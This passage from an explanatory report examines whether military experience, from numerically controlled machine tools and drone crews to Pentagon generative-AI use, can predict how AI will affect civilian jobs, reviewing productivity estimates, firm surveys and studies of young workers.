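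The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that Kuttner was wrong about who owned the NC machines. In a 1983 survey, plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the NC equipment. But Fallows agreed that Noble had overstated how far automation takes away workers' skills, and noted that small workshops were buying a growing share of the machines.

Noble seems right that the Air Force's priorities shaped the early machines, since Boustan and colleagues also attribute the machines' high cost partly to what the Air Force wanted. The claim that numerical control lacked economic advantages is weaker, because Japanese companies chose it for cheap machines that they sold to ordinary manufacturers without the Air Force paying for them. They may have chosen it partly because Americans had already spent years developing it, so their success doesn't show that record playback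 would have failed with the same support.

The dispute over skills matters more to a forecaster than the dispute over motives. Aerospace companies, then the closest civilian equivalent to the military, took programming away from machinists, but many small workshops did not. So the same machine could make a machinist's job less skilled in one factory and more skilled in another.

### Crews for remotely flown aircraft

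A Predator drone has no pilot on board, but it needs many people on the ground. In 2011 the Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours. The larger Global Hawk took about 300. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people for a mission, but missions usually lasted only a few hours. Keeping F-16s over the same place all day would have taken far more people.

Keeping one pilot on duty for a patrol day and night takes more than four pilots who each work 40 hours a week, even before leave and training. The Air Force aimed for about ten. A patrol also needs people to operate the cameras, to launch, land and repair the aircraft, and to study the video. It normally uses several aircraft in rotation, so that one can stay over the target while the others refuel or travel.

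The Air Force then went from flying about a dozen patrols at a time in the mid-2000s to about 60 a decade later. At 168 people each, 60 patrols would need about 10,000 people. Removing the pilot from the cockpit made long flights safer and more practical, and the military responded by watching more places for longer. This surveillance produced much of the video that Project Maven's software was later supposed to help analysts review.

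Small drones need fewer people, but Steckler reports that many of those in Ukraine still need a whole crew, not just a pilot.

The Predator was a useful guide to the kinds of jobs civilian drones require, but it would have been a poor guide to the number of people, since one person can inspect a roof with a camera drone. Someone still has to maintain a civilian drone, plan its flights and interpret its pictures, so a company that counted only the pilots it no longer needed would overestimate its savings.

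### The Wharton estimate

In August 2025, Wharton's Mack Institute estimated that generative AI could raise output per hour by as much as 17% among active-duty troops and the Pentagon's civilian staff. A 17% gain would let the military produce 17% more with the same number of jobs, or do the same amount of work in about 14.5% fewer hours (1 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 0.855).

The Mack Institute based the estimate on civilian data, not on measurements of military work. It sorted military occupations into five groups, matched each group with a study of civilians and applied that study's result to every employee's 2,080 working hours a year.

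| Military work | Civilians studied | Assumed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic office support | Call-centre workers | 14.0% |
| Intermediate office work | People doing writing tasks | 40.0% |
| Technical and specialised work | Programmers | 55.8% |
| Field operations | Doctors | 6.5% |
| Administration and professional work | Consultants | 25.1% |

Applying each result to a full working year probably overstates the gains. The 55.8% figure comes from an experiment in which programmers completed one coding task. If a military programmer spends a quarter of the year on similar tasks and the rest in meetings, testing and planning, the same saving would be about 14% of the year.

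The five percentages also measure different things. The call-centre figure is an increase in problems solved per hour, while the writing figure is a reduction in time. Someone who needs 40% less time can produce 67% more per hour, so combining the two figures makes the total hard to interpret.

The figure for field operations has the weakest support. It comes from an experiment in which doctors using GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on patient-care questions but spent longer on each case. The Mack Institute acknowledges the extra time and argues that fewer mistakes could save time later, which may be true of doctors but is a guess when applied to infantry.

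AI models have improved greatly since these experiments, so the real potential could now be well above 17%. But because the estimate is based on civilians, using it to predict civilian productivity would be circular.

### Time savings and staff cuts at the Pentagon

Public evidence that the military saves time by using generative AI is mostly anecdotal. Fortune (2026) repeats an account from Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, who asked a short-staffed team to write a report to Congress with GenAI.mil. About a week later, the team called it "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman didn't say which report, how many hours the work took or how long it would have taken without AI.

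There is little sign so far that AI has eliminated whole military occupations. In the clearest reclassification, the Army announced a new career path in December 2025 for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. This shows that the Army expects to need such specialists, but not whether it will need fewer people in other jobs.

The Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian staff in 2025 because of a policy to shrink the workforce. In February it announced plans to cut 5–8% of its civilian jobs. It froze most hiring and offered employees months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. Most of these people left before 9 December, when GenAI.mil opened and gave the department's staff general access to generative AI at work.

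The cuts may have increased AI use, since a team with too few people has a strong reason to try it. Glassman's short-staffed team could be an example. Anyone who later compares staff numbers with AI use will find that staff numbers fell as AI use rose, and could easily conclude that AI caused the cuts.

### Jobs at civilian firms

Most American firms surveyed by the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026 reported that AI had not yet changed how many people they employ. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives these results alongside those from two years earlier.

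| Effect of AI on the firm's total employment over six months | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased it | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased it | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These figures understate AI's effect among the firms that use it, because only about 18% of firms used AI in the second survey. If every firm that reported a change was a user, about 11% of users cut jobs because of AI and 13% added them. The true shares are probably lower, because in the first survey slightly more firms reported a change than said they were using AI. Some of those reports must have come from firms that had stopped using AI, used it in ways the survey didn't count, or misunderstood the question.

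In the same survey, 44% of firms that used AI said it helped employees with work they already did, and 10% said it did work that an employee used to do. This substitution is growing, but from a very low level. Within that 10%, the share reporting that AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the same survey to look at which firms cut jobs. Cuts were more common at firms that used AI in many parts of the business and invested in changing how they operated. Once the study accounted for these two factors, employees' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts. GenAI.mil mostly supports individual tasks, so even if troop numbers weren't fixed, its spread might have had little effect on military jobs so far. The link between broader AI use and job cuts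 is only a correlation, and firms that planned to cut jobs may have adopted AI more widely for that reason.

Executives in other countries have also seen little effect. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. These forecasts roughly fit the equation at the start of this section, since 0.8 − 1.4 is −0.6.

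A 0.7% cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. American employees, who answered the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives know more than employees about their firms' plans, but they may not know how quickly AI will improve or what their competitors will do. The survey ended in January 2026, and AI models have become much more capable since then.

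### Young workers

The strongest signs that AI affects jobs are among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

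The 19% gap compares the employment of young people in more exposed jobs with that in less exposed jobs. If the number in less exposed jobs had risen by 10%, for example, the number in more exposed jobs would have fallen by about 11%, not 19%. The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was largest in occupations where people use AI mostly to replace human tasks. The difference in employment was larger than the difference in base pay.

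The study doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. The gap remained when the team excluded technology companies and accounted for higher interest rates, but it shrank when they accounted for education. Some of the differences also began before generative AI, and the pattern was weaker in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of cause and effect.

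Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no comparable rise in unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. They studied June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates look for work. Unemployment was no higher than usual for summer, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

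Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a teacher adds to the gap in exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. The household survey that Fairlie and Wu used also covers far fewer people than the payroll records, so it could miss a modest effect.

Evidence from France fits this explanation. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI could do or assist with many tasks. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Companies that hire fewer people and lose fewer may be able to keep the same number of staff for a while, even as young people find it harder to get jobs there.

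If AI affects hiring first, troop numbers are an especially poor indicator of that effect. The armed forces have to keep recruiting young people, so steady recruitment would not show that businesses will keep hiring graduates.

### Which military measurements are useful

The military could still help forecasters by measuring how AI changes particular tasks. It employs accountants, mechanics, nurses and programmers, and it can test the same software on large groups of people with similar training.

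| Military measurement | Use in forecasting civilian jobs | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | High | Whether civilians do the same task with similar software, and whether the time includes checking the result |
| Training needed | Moderate | Whether the civilian workers start with similar skills and have time to practise |
| Error rate | Moderate | Whether both sides count the same mistakes and face similar cases |
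| Number of staff | Very low | Whether law or policy fixed the number |
| Pay | Very low | Whether pay can respond to demand for a particular skill |

Suppose an army supply office finds that AI cuts the time to prepare an order for parts from 50 minutes to 30 without increasing mistakes. A car-parts company with ten clerks might expect the same 40% saving. If the clerks spend all their time on orders, six could do the existing work. If they spend only half their time on orders, the company would need eight, and if faster service also brought in 25% more business of every kind, it would need all ten again. The army's measurement helps the company estimate the time saved on each order, but the company has to find out for itself how its clerks spend their time and how much more it could sell.

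When military figures are used to predict civilian ones, error rates need more care than times. An enemy may try to fool military software, so its error rate would overestimate the rate in a warehouse. Soldiers may also check results more thoroughly than a busy office would, so their error rate after checking would underestimate the office's. Training times can mislead too, because the military can order people to attend a course, while a small company may expect its staff to learn between other tasks.

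Military pay mostly follows a scale that Congress approves, based on rank and years of service. A programmer and a cook with the same rank and length of service get the same basic pay, even if AI changes the demand for their skills. Bonuses are a better measure of demand. In 2015, when the Air Force was short of drone pilots, it offered up to $25,000 a year to those who agreed to stay. If the armed forces started paying similar bonuses to people who can supervise AI systems, private employers would probably be competing for those people too.
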